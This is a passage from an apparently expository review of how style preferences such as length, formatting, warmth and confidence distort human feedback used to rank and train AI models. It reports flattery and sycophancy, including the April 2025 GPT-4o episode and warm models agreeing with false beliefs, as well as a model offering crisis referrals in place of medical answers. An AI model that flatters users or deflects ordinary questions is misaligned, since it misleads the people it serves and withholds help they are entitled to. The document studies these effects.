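Zilinskas and colleagues compared the rankings with seven such tests, covering areas like science, mathematics and coding. The broadest comparison, with the Epoch Capabilities Index, covered 38 of the models. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, agreement with the index was 0.717 for the raw ranking, 0.703 for the ranking adjusted for formatting, and 0.635 for the fully adjusted ranking. The formatting adjustment lowered agreement with all seven tests, and the full adjustment lowered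 it with six. The samples were small, and none of the seven differences between the raw and formatting-adjusted rankings was statistically clear.

So the adjustment may have left the ranking's match with capability unchanged or made it slightly worse. The seven tests are not enough to show whether it helped on average, and the Epoch comparison didn't include GPT-5.3 or Mistral Medium, which moved so much. Because the tests measure capability, a ranking could agree with them less and still better reflect whether answers are honest or considerate, but there is no evidence in the data that this one did.

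### Finding features nobody named in advance

Style control can only remove the effects of features that someone thought to measure. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) tried to discover the features from the data instead.

The method first turns each answer into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracts one answer's embedding from the other's. It then trains a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to reconstruct each difference from a short list of features. Here the list has 32 features, and only about four can be active for any one pair of answers. This limit makes each feature more likely to represent something recognisable, such as using emoji or answering without asking a clarifying question.

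A language model next reads five pairs with high values for a feature and describes what distinguishes the answers. A second model judges up to 300 new pairs using only that description, and the researchers drop the feature if the judgements don't match the feature's values. Finally, they estimate how strongly each feature predicts people's choices, holding the difference in word count constant.

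Movva and colleagues compared these predictions with those of a reward model that could use anything in the text. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the features scored 0.672 on average and the reward model 0.766. Across the datasets, the features recovered an average of 67% of the reward model's improvement over guessing and 84% of the improvement possible with the full embeddings, which is a lot for about four active features per pair. About a third of the reward model's improvement still has no description, so nobody can assign it to style or content.

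The researchers checked the method against explanations that some annotators had written for their choices. The method had not used these explanations. At least one of the four active features matched the explanation 60% of the time, compared with 33% for four inactive features picked at random.

A dataset can measure a preference only if the answers in a pair differ in the relevant way. If both answers in every pair are true, for example, the votes won't show a preference for truth, however strongly the voters hold it. In two of the datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, annotators received the same instruction to start conversations about values. PRISM's answers came from 21 different models and differed mostly in style, tone and whether the model would answer at all. In Community Alignment, one model wrote four answers with deliberately diverse values, so the pairs differed more in what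 they recommended.

The seven datasets also recorded quite different preferences. This table shows how much a feature changed an answer's chance of winning, in percentage points.

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic's annotators) | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| Arena (public voters) | Refuses the user's request | −31 |
| Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold | +19 |
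| PRISM | Has a neutral, formal tone | +9 |
| Reddit | Uses slang or informal language | +7 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |

Jokes made an answer more likely to be preferred on Reddit and Arena, but less likely in HH-RLHF. A developer who pools these datasets, as is common, would average opposite preferences about both style and safety.

After reading the examples, the researchers thought annotators had most likely voted against answers that mentioned sustainability because nobody had asked about it. The result could be mistaken for a dislike of environmentalism, but 75% of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. A reward model might still learn to mark down sustainability in conversations where it's relevant.

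The strongest preference in the Arena data was against refusals. In pairs with high values for the refusal feature, one model correctly refused a toxic request and the other often produced unsafe content. Voters overwhelmingly chose the unsafe answer. Controlling for length, lists, headers and bold would leave this preference in the models' estimated strengths. Style-controlled strengths therefore still reflect everything the chosen features did not capture, including preferences that conflict with the developer's principles.

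Movva and colleagues then reversed the labels on up to 1,000 of the pairs where this feature was strongest, and trained a reward model on the result. On the safety questions in RewardBench 2, where guessing scores 25%, the model trained on the original votes scored 8.9%, so it had learned to prefer unsafe answers. The model trained after 1,000 reversals scored 46.2%, with no clear loss on mathematics, instruction following or the test's other subjects.

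This is good evidence that developers can find one kind of preference in a large dataset and change it without affecting much else. However, the researchers relied on their own judgement, not the data, to decide that the preference was wrong, and choosing which features to correct is itself a value judgement. They also first removed prompts with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding questions, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether the method could isolate a preference for accuracy.

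One of their findings does suggest a way to recognise tastes. In Community Alignment, where they could follow individual annotators, they measured how much the effect of each feature varied from person to person. The preference for paragraphs over bulleted lists varied by far the most. Most people preferred lists, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. We'd expect people to disagree like this about a taste, but they also disagree about politics, which isn't only a matter of taste.

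### Checking a list of traits

Another way to analyze votes is to start with a list of traits and have an AI decide which answer shows each trait more. Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) did this with Gemini 2.5 Flash in *Feedback Forensics*. Their toolkit can also generate new traits automatically, but their main experiments used a list they compiled by hand.

A trait's strength measures how closely it follows people's votes. It is the share of pairs in which the trait separates the two answers, multiplied by Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance. Suppose one answer is clearly more confident in half of the pairs, and people choose that answer in 60% of those pairs. Chance agreement is 50%, so kappa is (0.6 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.2, and the strength is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1.

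In 10,000 Chatbot Arena conversations, structured formatting scored 0.17, verbosity 0.16, factual correctness 0.11 and confidence 0.10. Findeis and colleagues test each trait separately, so a long, well-organised and correct answer counts towards all three. The scores therefore can't establish whether voters care more about layout than truth. The correctness score also depends on an AI judge, which may miss errors or mistake a confident answer for a correct one.

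Refusing to answer scored only −0.05, which looks much smaller than the 31-point penalty that Movva and colleagues found, mostly because the two figures use different units. A 31-point penalty corresponds to a kappa of about −0.31. Multiplying that by 16%, the share of Arena pairs in which they found the refusal feature, gives −0.05. The match is partly luck, since the samples differ, but the two methods seem to have found the same effect. The same calculation for formatting gives 0.09. Findeis and colleagues reported an effect about twice as strong, perhaps partly because they didn't hold length constant.

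The size of the style part also depends on who votes. In MultiPref, a dataset in which several people and an AI judged the same answers, verbosity scored 0.30 and 0.32 for two sets of expert labels, 0.37 for both sets of non-expert labels, and 0.38 for GPT-4 Turbo. The experts liked the same traits as everyone else, but less strongly. A correction estimated from non-experts would therefore remove too much from experts' votes.

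Findeis and colleagues also compared Meta's public release of Llama 4 Maverick with the experimental version that competed in Chatbot Arena and dropped under sentiment control. The Arena version was more verbose, used more bold and italics, and sounded more enthusiastic in nearly every pair, so votes for one version were a poor guide to the other.

### When the longer answer is also the better one

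All of these results come from votes on answers as models wrote them. Nobody changed only the style of an answer and asked people to vote again. The coefficient on length may therefore reflect that people like long answers, or that long answers are more often good. LMSYS acknowledged this problem in 2024. A model that works through a reasoning problem step by step will write more and is also more likely to get the answer right.

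Suppose voters have no taste for length at all and care only about completeness. Let one standard deviation of extra completeness add 0.5 to an answer's log-odds, and let answers that are one standard deviation longer be half a standard deviation more complete on average. If the fit includes length but not completeness, then roughly:

measured γ = taste for length + (value of completeness × completeness that comes with length)

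0.25 = 0 + (0.5 × 0.5)

LMSYS measured a length coefficient of 0.249, but voters who don't care about length at all could produce this result if they prefer complete answers and those tend to be longer. Including a strength for each model only partly solves this problem, because it captures how complete a model's answers are on average but not how their completeness varies from one question to the next.

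If this is what happened, style control takes credit away from models for being thorough. Suppose both answers to the bleach question correctly warn against mixing, but one also explains what to do if you've already breathed in the gas. Its extra 80 words might save somebody from serious harm, but style control would count them as style. The error can also go the other way if models tend to pad their answers when they don't know much. Longer answers will then be worse on average, and the measured γ will understate how much people like length.

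The French votes suggest that length partly reflects content. Among shorter answers, one standard deviation of extra length went with 44.6% higher odds of winning, compared with 6.3% among longer answers. We'd expect this if the first few hundred words answer the question and the rest add little, but also if people like length until they get tired of reading.

Formatting may also be useful. Zilinskas and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 103 studies in which signals such as headings and emphasised text helped learners remember and apply material. A voter who prefers an answer with clear headings may be choosing the one they understood, although reading a chatbot's answer isn't the same as studying. The models that used the most formatting also tended to win more votes overall. Either the formatting won the votes or better models format more, and we can't tell which from the votes.

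Tone has the same problem. LMArena's example of a "very negative" answer bluntly but correctly tells a user that Egypt was never transported across the Golden Gate Bridge and that the question is nonsense. Its example of a "negative" answer gets a puzzle wrong, concluding that a girl has seven sisters when she has one. If negative answers are wrong more often, some of the penalty for a negative tone is a penalty for being wrong, and controlling for tone would partly excuse the mistakes.

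The adjustment is still useful. If the style-controlled ranking differs sharply from the raw one, a developer knows that a model's position depends on factors correlated with presentation. Zilinskas and colleagues therefore recommend publishing both rankings, without treating either as the correct one. Using the coefficients to decide what to remove from a reward model is riskier. In the earlier toy model, *a* was the reward for being correct and *b* the reward for being long and bulleted. A developer who estimates *b* from ordinary votes and then shrinks it may also shrink part of *a*.

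An experiment could separate some of these effects. LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomised trials, and Zilinskas and colleagues were still calling for them in 2026. A voting site could show some people an answer with bold text and others the same words without it, and any difference in votes would come from the bold. Length is harder to test, because adding 200 words to an answer usually changes what it tells the reader. If the extra words tell the reader nothing, the experiment measures people's taste for padding, which may differ from their taste for long answers.

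## What happens when style and principle are bound together in one answer?

Removing the word "possibly" from an answer changes what the answer claims, while removing bold type does not. Confidence, warmth and agreement can likewise affect both an answer's style and its honesty.

### Mistakes that raters miss

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2025) made deliberately flawed answers. Some had factual errors, some had grammatical errors, and some were too short. When crowd workers, experts and language models compared them, factual errors lowered an answer's rating less than bad grammar or brevity did.

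People who seem to care more about grammar than truth may simply have missed the factual errors. A fluent reader can see a missing verb, but spotting a wrong date requires knowing the right one or looking it up. Wu and Aji also asked for separate judgements on several dimensions, including factual accuracy. This significantly improved the language models' evaluations, particularly on accuracy, but not the crowd workers'. If the crowd workers had noticed the errors and not minded them, a direct question about accuracy should have helped. They probably didn't notice, although Wu and Aji leave the question open.

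If someone overlooks an error when labelling an answer, their label contains no judgement about that error, however much they care about truth. Giving style less weight later therefore can't recover that judgement.

Confident wording seems to make errors harder to catch. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2024) varied how assertive generated answers were and found that assertiveness distorted annotators' judgements about errors. Annotators also preferred the more assertive answers. The paper offers preliminary evidence that RLHF then makes models more assertive. This experiment and Wu and Aji's first circulated in 2023, and current models make fewer obvious mistakes, so raters today probably miss a larger share of the ones that remain.

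A developer could treat assertiveness as style and control for it, as leaderboards do for length. But confidence, unlike bullet points, has a correct amount. Suppose an assistant is right 70% of the time on some kind of question. One standard way to score its stated confidence is to take the squared gap between the probability it gives and the outcome, counting 1 for right and 0 for wrong. Lower is better. If the assistant always says it is 95% sure, its average score is:

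0.7 × (1 − 0.95)² + 0.3 × (0 − 0.95)² = 0.27

If it says 70%, the score is:

0.7 × (1 − 0.7)² + 0.3 × (0 − 0.7)² = 0.21

No other figure does better than 70%. A developer can therefore check confidence against the facts over many answers. A rater who sees only one answer can't do this, and will reasonably prefer a bluff that happens to be right over a hedged answer.

### Does training for warmth make models less accurate?

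In principle, warmth should be easier to separate from truth, because people can correct a friend kindly. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested whether models keep warmth and truth separate. They took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the assistant's replies in a warmer tone, with instructions to preserve the meaning and the facts. They then fine-tuned five models, which means they trained finished models a little further, on the rewritten conversations.

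On four sets of questions with checkable answers, the warm models' chance of an error rose by 7.4 percentage points on average. The gap between warm and original models was 11 points when the user stated a false belief and 11.9 when the user expressed sadness. In one example, a user who feels down suggests that the Earth is flat, and the warm model sympathises and agrees. Sometimes a warm model only softens the correction. In an example from the Oxford Internet Institute's summary of the paper (2026), most models say the claim that coughing prevents a heart attack is a hoax, while a warmer one might call coughing "an interesting response".

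Fine-tuning can damage a model whatever the tone of the examples, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on cold rewrites of the same conversations. Compared with the original models, the cold models had error rates ranging from 3 percentage points higher to 13 points lower. The warm models did worse than the cold ones throughout, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of the conditions. Warm replies were also shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average effect only to 7 points.

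Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, dispute that warmth causes the errors. They rebuilt the dataset with more conversations (15,870) and added a version that kept ChatGPT's original replies. If warmth were the cause, models trained on the original replies should do better than models trained on the warm ones, but on average across the three models in the experiment, they did not.

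| Questions | Extra errors after warm training, Ibrahim and colleagues | Extra errors after warm training, Shi and colleagues | Extra errors after training on original replies, Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 4.9 points | 7 points | 7 points |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 8.4 points | 6 points | 7 points |
| Medical exams (MedQA) | 8.6 points | 5 points | 5 points |

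Shi and colleagues blame the mismatch between long, casual conversations and short test questions. That explains their own results well, but not why Ibrahim and colleagues' cold models, trained on the same conversations as the warm ones, didn't lose performance.

Both studies may be right about different models. Shi and colleagues fine-tuned models with roughly 8 billion parameters, while Ibrahim and colleagues ran the cold control only on models with 32 billion or more. The one 8-billion-parameter model in the earlier study also lost 8.6 points on a test of general knowledge after warm training, unlike the larger models, so any fine-tuning may damage small models more easily. The controls also differ, because GPT-4o wrote the cold replies, while the originals came from whatever version of ChatGPT people were using at the time.

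The challenge is also weaker where Ibrahim and colleagues found the largest effects. The comparison between warm and original replies used plain questions, without an added false belief or sad message. Shi and colleagues ran a separate test for sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear even when it is wrong. But their models gave the sycophantic answer more than 90% of the time before any fine-tuning, so warmth could not have raised that rate much.

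A second experiment by Shi and colleagues suggests that the choice of tone still matters. They trained models on 4,803 examples that resembled the test tasks. One version of the examples was warm throughout, while the other used a direct tone for mathematics, a professional one for medicine, a firm one for users who wanted agreement, and a warm one only for emotional support. On a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure, the three models scored 15, 29 and 7 points higher when trained on the varied tones than when trained on the warm version.

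This experiment had no neutral version, so it can't show how much harm the warmth did. The training examples also changed both what the assistant said and how it said it, because a firm reply to someone with a false belief tells them they're wrong.

The link between a pleasant manner and sycophancy also varies between models. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) gave 13 open-weight models agreeable and disagreeable personas. Agreeableness made Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B notably more sycophantic, but in some other models it had no effect or the opposite effect. A developer therefore has to test a particular model to know whether a warmer tone makes it less accurate.

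### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model overly agreeable. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday the 27th, the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

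The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The company thought the ratings had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy, because user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

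A small change in weights can reverse which answer training rewards. Suppose the primary signal scores a frank answer 1 point above a flattering one, and the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer 1.5 points above the frank one. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight, the frank answer leads by 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.5. At 50% each, it trails by 0.25, even though users' taste for flattery hasn't changed.

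OpenAI had several chances to catch the problem. Its automated test results generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI's release process had no test for it. The company released the update based on the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision.

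OpenAI's model specification, its published document on how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy. But the testers who noticed a breach of this standard described it as a matter of tone, so anyone sorting feedback into tastes and principles could easily have put their warning among the tastes.

OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that the update gave too much weight to short-term feedback and that OpenAI will weight long-term satisfaction heavily. This change may help if people come to resent flattery. Favouring newer ratings over older ones wouldn't help, because new ratings can reward flattery just as old ones can.

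Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2024) had already warned in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* that human feedback can encourage answers that match a user's beliefs rather than truthful ones. The problem did not end with the rollback. The review *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) summarises a 2026 study in which 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did on average.

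### Hedges, warnings and refusals

"See a doctor" can be good advice, a verbal habit or a way to avoid answering, so cautious language is hard to classify by its wording alone. Reward models can also be very sensitive to wording.

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) tests this by adding a stock phrase to each of two answers. In one example, the question is when the Declaration of Independence was signed. The better answer gives 2 August 1776, and the worse one gives 4 July. The better answer gets a warning that it may be harmful or misleading, and the worse one gets a sentence calling it helpful and safe. The reward model then switches its preference to the wrong date.

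The paper treats these additions as leaving the meaning unchanged. The date does stay the same, but a warning that the answer may be misleading adds a claim about the answer, and here that claim is false. A reader who believed it would have reason to trust the answer less. The reward model wrongly treats an answer's statement that it is safe as evidence that it is. An assistant trained against such a reward model could learn to add reassurances instead of becoming safer.

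A model can also offer caution instead of help. In another of their tests, Shi and colleagues wrapped ordinary questions in sad, angry, happy or desperate messages. The original Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on medical reasoning fell from 43% to 29%, and the model sometimes directed people to crisis support instead of answering their medical question. A rater who compared such a reply with a plain medical answer might choose it because it was kind or seemed safe, or reject it because it didn't answer the question, and the label wouldn't show the rater's reason.

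Style and principle are somewhat easier to separate in refusals, because the decision to refuse is distinct from its wording. In Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment, warm and original models refused harmful requests at similar rates, so changing the tone had little effect on the decision. But a vote against a refusal doesn't show whether the voter disliked the decision or the wording. Arena's voters strongly preferred answers that didn't refuse, and some may have objected to being lectured while others wanted the unsafe content. A developer would want to give the objection to lecturing less weight if users' taste in refusals changed, and should never have rewarded the desire for unsafe content.

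### What a model learns when value and style coincide

If every label that rewards a principle also rewards a style, a model could learn either. Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Value Benchmark*, built a test to find out which one language models pick up. They show a model 5, 20 or 40 choices by an imaginary user. The user might always choose an AI system that avoids harm and uses formal language over one that is fair and uses informal language. The test then swaps the styles:

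| | First option | Second option |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | Avoids harm, formal (the user always picks this) | Fair, informal |
| Test | Avoids harm, informal | Fair, formal |

In the test, a model that has inferred the value predicts that the user will pick the first option, while a model that has inferred the style predicts the second. The benchmark uses 11 values, including honesty-like duties such as fidelity, and 20 pairs of surface preferences, such as formal or informal forms of address.

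Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta followed the underlying value only 30% of the time on average, and all scored below the 50% expected from guessing. More examples made almost no difference, and the larger models did slightly worse overall than the smaller ones. Explicitly telling the models to follow the value raised the average to 33%. Asking them to reason step by step lowered it to 25%, apparently because their reasoning often mentioned the surface features.

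In the toy reward model from the bleach example, if the short, correct answer has a 30% chance of beating the long, wrong one, then *a* is about 0.6 and *b* is about 1.4. Correctness would account for less than a third of the correct answer's winning score. Fading *b* would help there, but the model would still have learned far too little about correctness.

The comparison is only rough, because Ashkinaze and colleagues didn't train any models. They put the examples in the prompt and measured what finished models inferred from them. Value and style also coincided perfectly in the examples, so either prediction was consistent with all of them. Real preference data usually contains some pairs that separate the two. And people don't always act on their values, so a score of 100% wouldn't necessarily be right. The 33% result is harder to excuse, since those models had explicit instructions about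 which pattern to follow.

The researchers also checked that people recognise the distinction between deep values and shallow preferences. They defined both, partly in terms of Frankfurt's second-order desires, and asked crowd workers to rate a list of candidates. Excluding undecided ratings, the workers agreed with the researchers' classification 70% of the time. Agreement was 90% for the surface preferences in the benchmark, but the researchers had kept only the ones that people tended to find shallow. The models therefore did badly on the easy cases, and cases involving confidence and hedging would presumably be harder.

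*EVALUESTEER* combines four dimensions of style (confidence, warmth, length and reading difficulty) with four dimensions of value from the World Values Survey (traditional, secular-rational, survival and self-expression). It has 165,888 synthetic pairs of answers for 288 imaginary users. A reward model, or a language model acting as one, reads a user's profile and picks the answer that the user should prefer.

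The best models were right more than 99% of the time when the profile contained only the relevant preferences. The researchers had kept only conversations that GPT-4.1 judged perfectly under those conditions, which makes this result less impressive. When the profile contained everything about the user, no model reached much more than 75%. In some pairs, one answer matched the user's values and the other matched their taste in style. If the instructions didn't specify which mattered more, the six models chose the style match over the values match by 33 percentage points on average, or about 66% to 34%.

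The profiles contained about 200 statements about values and only four about style, so the models may have had trouble finding the relevant value. The researchers therefore repeated the test with four statements of each kind, and the models still favoured style. This result is similar to Ashkinaze and colleagues', although the two tests use different models and tasks. But both use invented users, so neither can establish that real people would want their values to take priority over their style preferences.

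### Comparing reward models with people

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, asked both people and models about five features: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each feature, a language model rewrote answers to add more of it while trying to keep everything else the same. A second rewrite produced the comparison answer, so both versions went through the same process. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the researchers took the majority view.

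Reward models tended to choose the version with more of the feature, while people slightly preferred the version with less. On average, the features had a moderate positive correlation with the reward models' choices (+0.36) and a weak negative correlation with people's choices (−0.12). Reward models and language models acting as judges disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of comparisons.

The average hides large differences. Reward models chose the list version in 89.5% of pairs and disagreed with people in only about 15%, so people must have preferred the list in at least about three-quarters of pairs. The Compar:IA votes couldn't show whether people liked lists or just the longer answers that contained them. Here both versions had much the same content, so this is better evidence that people like lists themselves.

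For jargon and vagueness, reward models disagreed with people more than half the time. Some of this disagreement may come from the training data. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs where only one answer contained jargon, annotators had chosen the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time. They may have chosen it because it was more expert, and the reward model may have learned to reward the vocabulary. When Bharadwaj and colleagues trained reward models on extra pairs in which the version with the unwanted feature lost, average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, with little change in performance on a general test of reward models.

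Language models acting as judges chose the sycophantic version about 75–85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. The human result seems to conflict with the GPT-4o episode, perhaps because these raters were reading flattery addressed to somebody else, whereas a ChatGPT user who presses thumbs-up may be responding to praise for their own idea. Labels from professional annotators may therefore understate how much users like flattery.

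Even with careful rewriting, some of the five features can't be separated from content. In the paper's example of vagueness, the specific answer says that exercise reduces visceral fat, which lowers inflammation and the risk of diabetes. The vague answer says that exercise helps with weight and supports health. The vague answer contains less information, so a preference for the specific one is a preference about substance.

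### Which features resist classification?

Lists, bold type and forms of address are fairly easy to classify as style in ordinary conversation. A developer can change them without changing what the answer claims, and can usually judge them without knowing whether the answer is true. Confidence, agreement, vagueness and warnings are different, because changing them changes what the answer claims, and judging them usually requires knowing whether it is true. The right amount of confidence depends on the evidence, the right amount of detail depends on how much is known, and a warning is right only if there is something to warn about.

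Agreement shows why counting such a feature across a whole dataset goes wrong. Suppose users are right in 80% of conversations, and labellers care only about truth but make mistakes 10% of the time. They choose the answer that agrees with the user in 90% of the conversations where the user is right, and in 10% of those where the user is wrong:

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

The agreeing answer wins 74% of the time, so the labels appear to show a strong taste for agreement, even though the labelers have none. If the developer gives that apparent taste less weight, the assistant becomes less willing to agree with users who are right. To avoid this, the developer has to record whether the user was right and look only at how often agreement wins when the user was wrong.

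Warmth, by contrast, can mostly be separated from the facts, since a sympathetic answer can still say that the Earth is round. It is hard to classify, though, because models can also learn to give in to users when they learn to use kind words, as Ibrahim and colleagues found. A developer can reasonably treat a preference for warmth as a taste, but still has to check accuracy after making a model more or less warm.

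Sometimes the boundary between a value and a fact is unclear. *EVALUESTEER* draws on survey statements, including one that immigrants increase crime rates. The survey uses this statement to measure attitudes, but its truth in a given country is partly an empirical question. An assistant that tells each user what fits their profile would be flattering them on this question, even if the same approach respects their values on some others.

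## Have people's standards and tastes for AI answers changed?

Ordinary votes can't show whether people's tastes in AI answers change faster than their principles, because the models and the questions change along with the voters. A better test would have people judge the same thing at different times.

### Harsher verdicts on unchanged models

A voter on Arena can choose answer A, answer B, a tie or "both are bad". Choosing A or B ranks one answer above the other, while "both are bad" is an absolute verdict, because it compares the answers with a standard the voter has in mind.

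Chen and colleagues used Arena's public log to test whether people's judgments of the same models changed over time. Some companies offer dated versions of their models that are meant to stay unchanged, such as OpenAI's gpt-4-0314, and models with published weights also stay fixed. From May 2023 to August 2024, visitors cast 1,260,967 votes on pairs in which both models were fixed, and they saw the models' names only after voting.

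For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, which is large compared with the average of 17.1% over the whole period. Fourteen pairs had at least 50 votes in both May–October 2023 and February–August 2024. The share rose in all fourteen, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

The extra votes replaced votes for A or B, while ties hardly changed. Among people who picked a winner, the ranking held steady in 2024. The higher-rated model won about two-thirds of the time, with a trend of 0.00 points a month. The ranking was less steady in 2023, when the higher-rated model's share of wins fell by as much as 9.4 points before partly recovering. But Arena had few voters then, and they were judging a small set of early models.

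A simple rule explains how the two kinds of verdict can come apart. Let q_A and q_B be the quality of each answer as the voter sees it, and let r be the lowest quality the voter will accept. The voter clicks "both are bad" when

max(q_A, q_B) < r

Suppose a voter scores answer A 6 and answer B 5. If the bar r is 5.5, A wins. If r rises to 6.5, the voter calls both answers bad, though they would still rank A above B. The voter would also call both bad if r stayed at 5.5 but they read more closely, found a mistake in each answer and scored them 5 and 4. We can't tell from the votes whether the bar rose or the voter read more closely, and Chen and colleagues call both changes "pickier".

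### Was it the voters who changed?

The trend may have other explanations. People may have started asking harder questions, companies can change the hidden instructions they give an otherwise unchanged model, and Arena redesigned its voting page several times. Chen and colleagues checked each explanation by measuring the trend again where that explanation should matter less. They also compared the same voters over time, and newcomers with earlier newcomers.

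| Votes compared, always on the same pair of models | Monthly rise in "both are bad" |
|---|---|
| All votes | 1.71 points |
| Easy, single-question prompts in English | 1.30 points |
| Models whose answers kept a stable length | 1.16 points |
| Votes between one change to Arena's page and the next | 1.03 points |
| Same voter, seen over at least a month | 1.90 points |
| Same voter judging the same pair, over a month apart | 2.30 points |
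| Each voter's first recorded vote, by month of arrival | 1.25 points |

The rise is smaller in the rows that control for harder prompts, altered models and page changes, so these changes may explain part of the rise. However, some of the rows also cover different models and periods.

Prompts are the hardest of the three to rule out. The log records each prompt's language, whether it involves code or mathematics, and seven tags for difficulty, but these explain very little of how people vote. If a complete description of the prompts could explain 2.6% of the variation in votes, the unrecorded features would have to be 36 times as closely tied to the trend as the recorded ones to account for the whole trend. If it could explain 10%, they would have to be only 2.7 times as closely tied.

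Answers from supposedly fixed models also changed in length over time. Only eight of the 40 models that Chen and colleagues checked kept a stable answer length. Answers from Llama 3 70B, for example, grew by about 6% a month. Different prompts or different settings could have caused this.

The last three rows of the table matter most for stored labels. Individual voters became harsher, so enthusiasts leaving and sceptics arriving can't be the only cause. People who arrived later were also harsher from their first vote, perhaps because they had already used better models elsewhere. The evidence on individuals is weakened, though, because Arena's log identifies voters by network address and may count a whole office as one person.

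Standards seem to have risen gradually. Voters were no harsher just after seeing a strong model than after seeing a weak one. Between May 2023 and August 2024, the models on Arena improved so much that an average one from the end of that period would be expected to score about 78% against an average one from the start. Yet voters chose "both are bad" almost as often at the start (19.4% of all votes on the site) as at the end (20.6%), so their standards apparently rose about as fast as the models improved. However, the models' average rating rose in almost a straight line, so anything else that grew steadily over those months would fit the votes just as well.

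### Using unchanged models to correct the drift

Because nearly every fixed model showed the same drift, researchers can use votes on some models to correct votes on others. Chen and colleagues tested this on 18 fixed models with at least 10,000 votes each. For each model, they measured how the share of "both are bad" votes changed from month to month on pairs that did not include it. They then subtracted those changes from that share on the model's own pairs.

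Suppose a model's share of "both are bad" votes rises from 15% in January to 22% in June. If the share for other fixed pairs rises by 6 points over the same months, the model's corrected figure for June is 16%, which leaves only one point of the increase to be explained by something specific to that model.

Before the correction, 17 of the 18 models appeared to be getting significantly worse. The correction reduced the average trend from +1.40 points a month to +0.19. Three models still had a significant rise and one had a significant fall, so the correction doesn't work perfectly for every model.

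Developers could do something similar by asking people to judge the same set of old answers in every round of labelling. Saved answers would be a stricter reference than fixed models, because fixed models still receive new prompts. But Chen and colleagues advise against removing all of the drift. If people now need more from an assistant, a measure of their satisfaction should reflect that.

The correction matters most for labels such as thumbs-up ratings or judgements that an answer is acceptable. Raters in 2024 were more likely than similar raters in 2023 to reject a given answer, so a developer who pools labels from both years mixes two standards. Choices between two answers look safer, at least for 2024.

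### A higher standard of what?

Arena's log contains no text from the prompts or the answers, so it can't show whether voters judged more harshly because of style or substance. Voters who had grown used to well-organised answers may have rejected plain ones. They may also have learned from better models that a correct proof was possible, and stopped accepting a nearly correct one.

These explanations have opposite implications for the proposal. If expectations about layout rose, a developer could reasonably give old judgements about layout less weight. If expectations about accuracy rose, the old labels would be out of date on accuracy, which the proposal protects. People would still hold the principle that answers should be true, but they would apply it more strictly, and a "good enough" label from 2023 would reflect too low a standard.

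The steady ranking doesn't show that tastes were steady either. Suppose two pairs of models receive equal numbers of votes. In one pair the stronger model writes the longer answers, and in the other it writes the shorter ones. The stronger model wins 67% of the time in both. If voters' preference for longer answers then weakens, its win rate might fall to 62% in the first pair and rise to 72% in the second, and the average would still be 67%. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their pooled figure could hide changes like this.

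### Asking the same people after two years

Another way to look for change is to ask people directly. In late 2023, the PRISM study asked 1,500 people to describe in a few sentences how an AI model should behave. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) brought back 530 of them in September 2025. Among those 530, the share who used language models daily had risen from 5% to 32%, and the share who had never used one had fallen from 19% to 2%.

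The researchers showed each of the 530 people their own statement from 2023 and asked whether it still represented their preferences. 92% agreed or strongly agreed that it did. When invited to edit the statement, 47% did, changing an average of 121 characters.

Kirk and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to extract short topics from the statements, such as "honest" or "human-like", and then grouped the topics into 20 themes. Some themes are about style, including formality, professional tone, and humour and creativity, while others are about values, including honesty, factual truth and preventing harm. Only one theme, a wish for personalised guidance, became significantly more common, rising from 42.2% of people to 49.8%.

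Someone who wants advice adapted to their circumstances is asking for different content as well as a different manner, so that wish falls on both sides of the division. The edits covered both sides too. Some people changed the tone or personality they wanted, while others asked for better evidence or added limits on what the AI should do, such as acting as a therapist. Some kept an old rule but added exceptions.

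The method probably overstates stability, because people tend to agree with their own earlier statements when they see them again. More than half of the participants left their statements unchanged, so their text could not contribute to any change in the themes between the two years. They might have stressed different things if they had written new statements without seeing the old ones.

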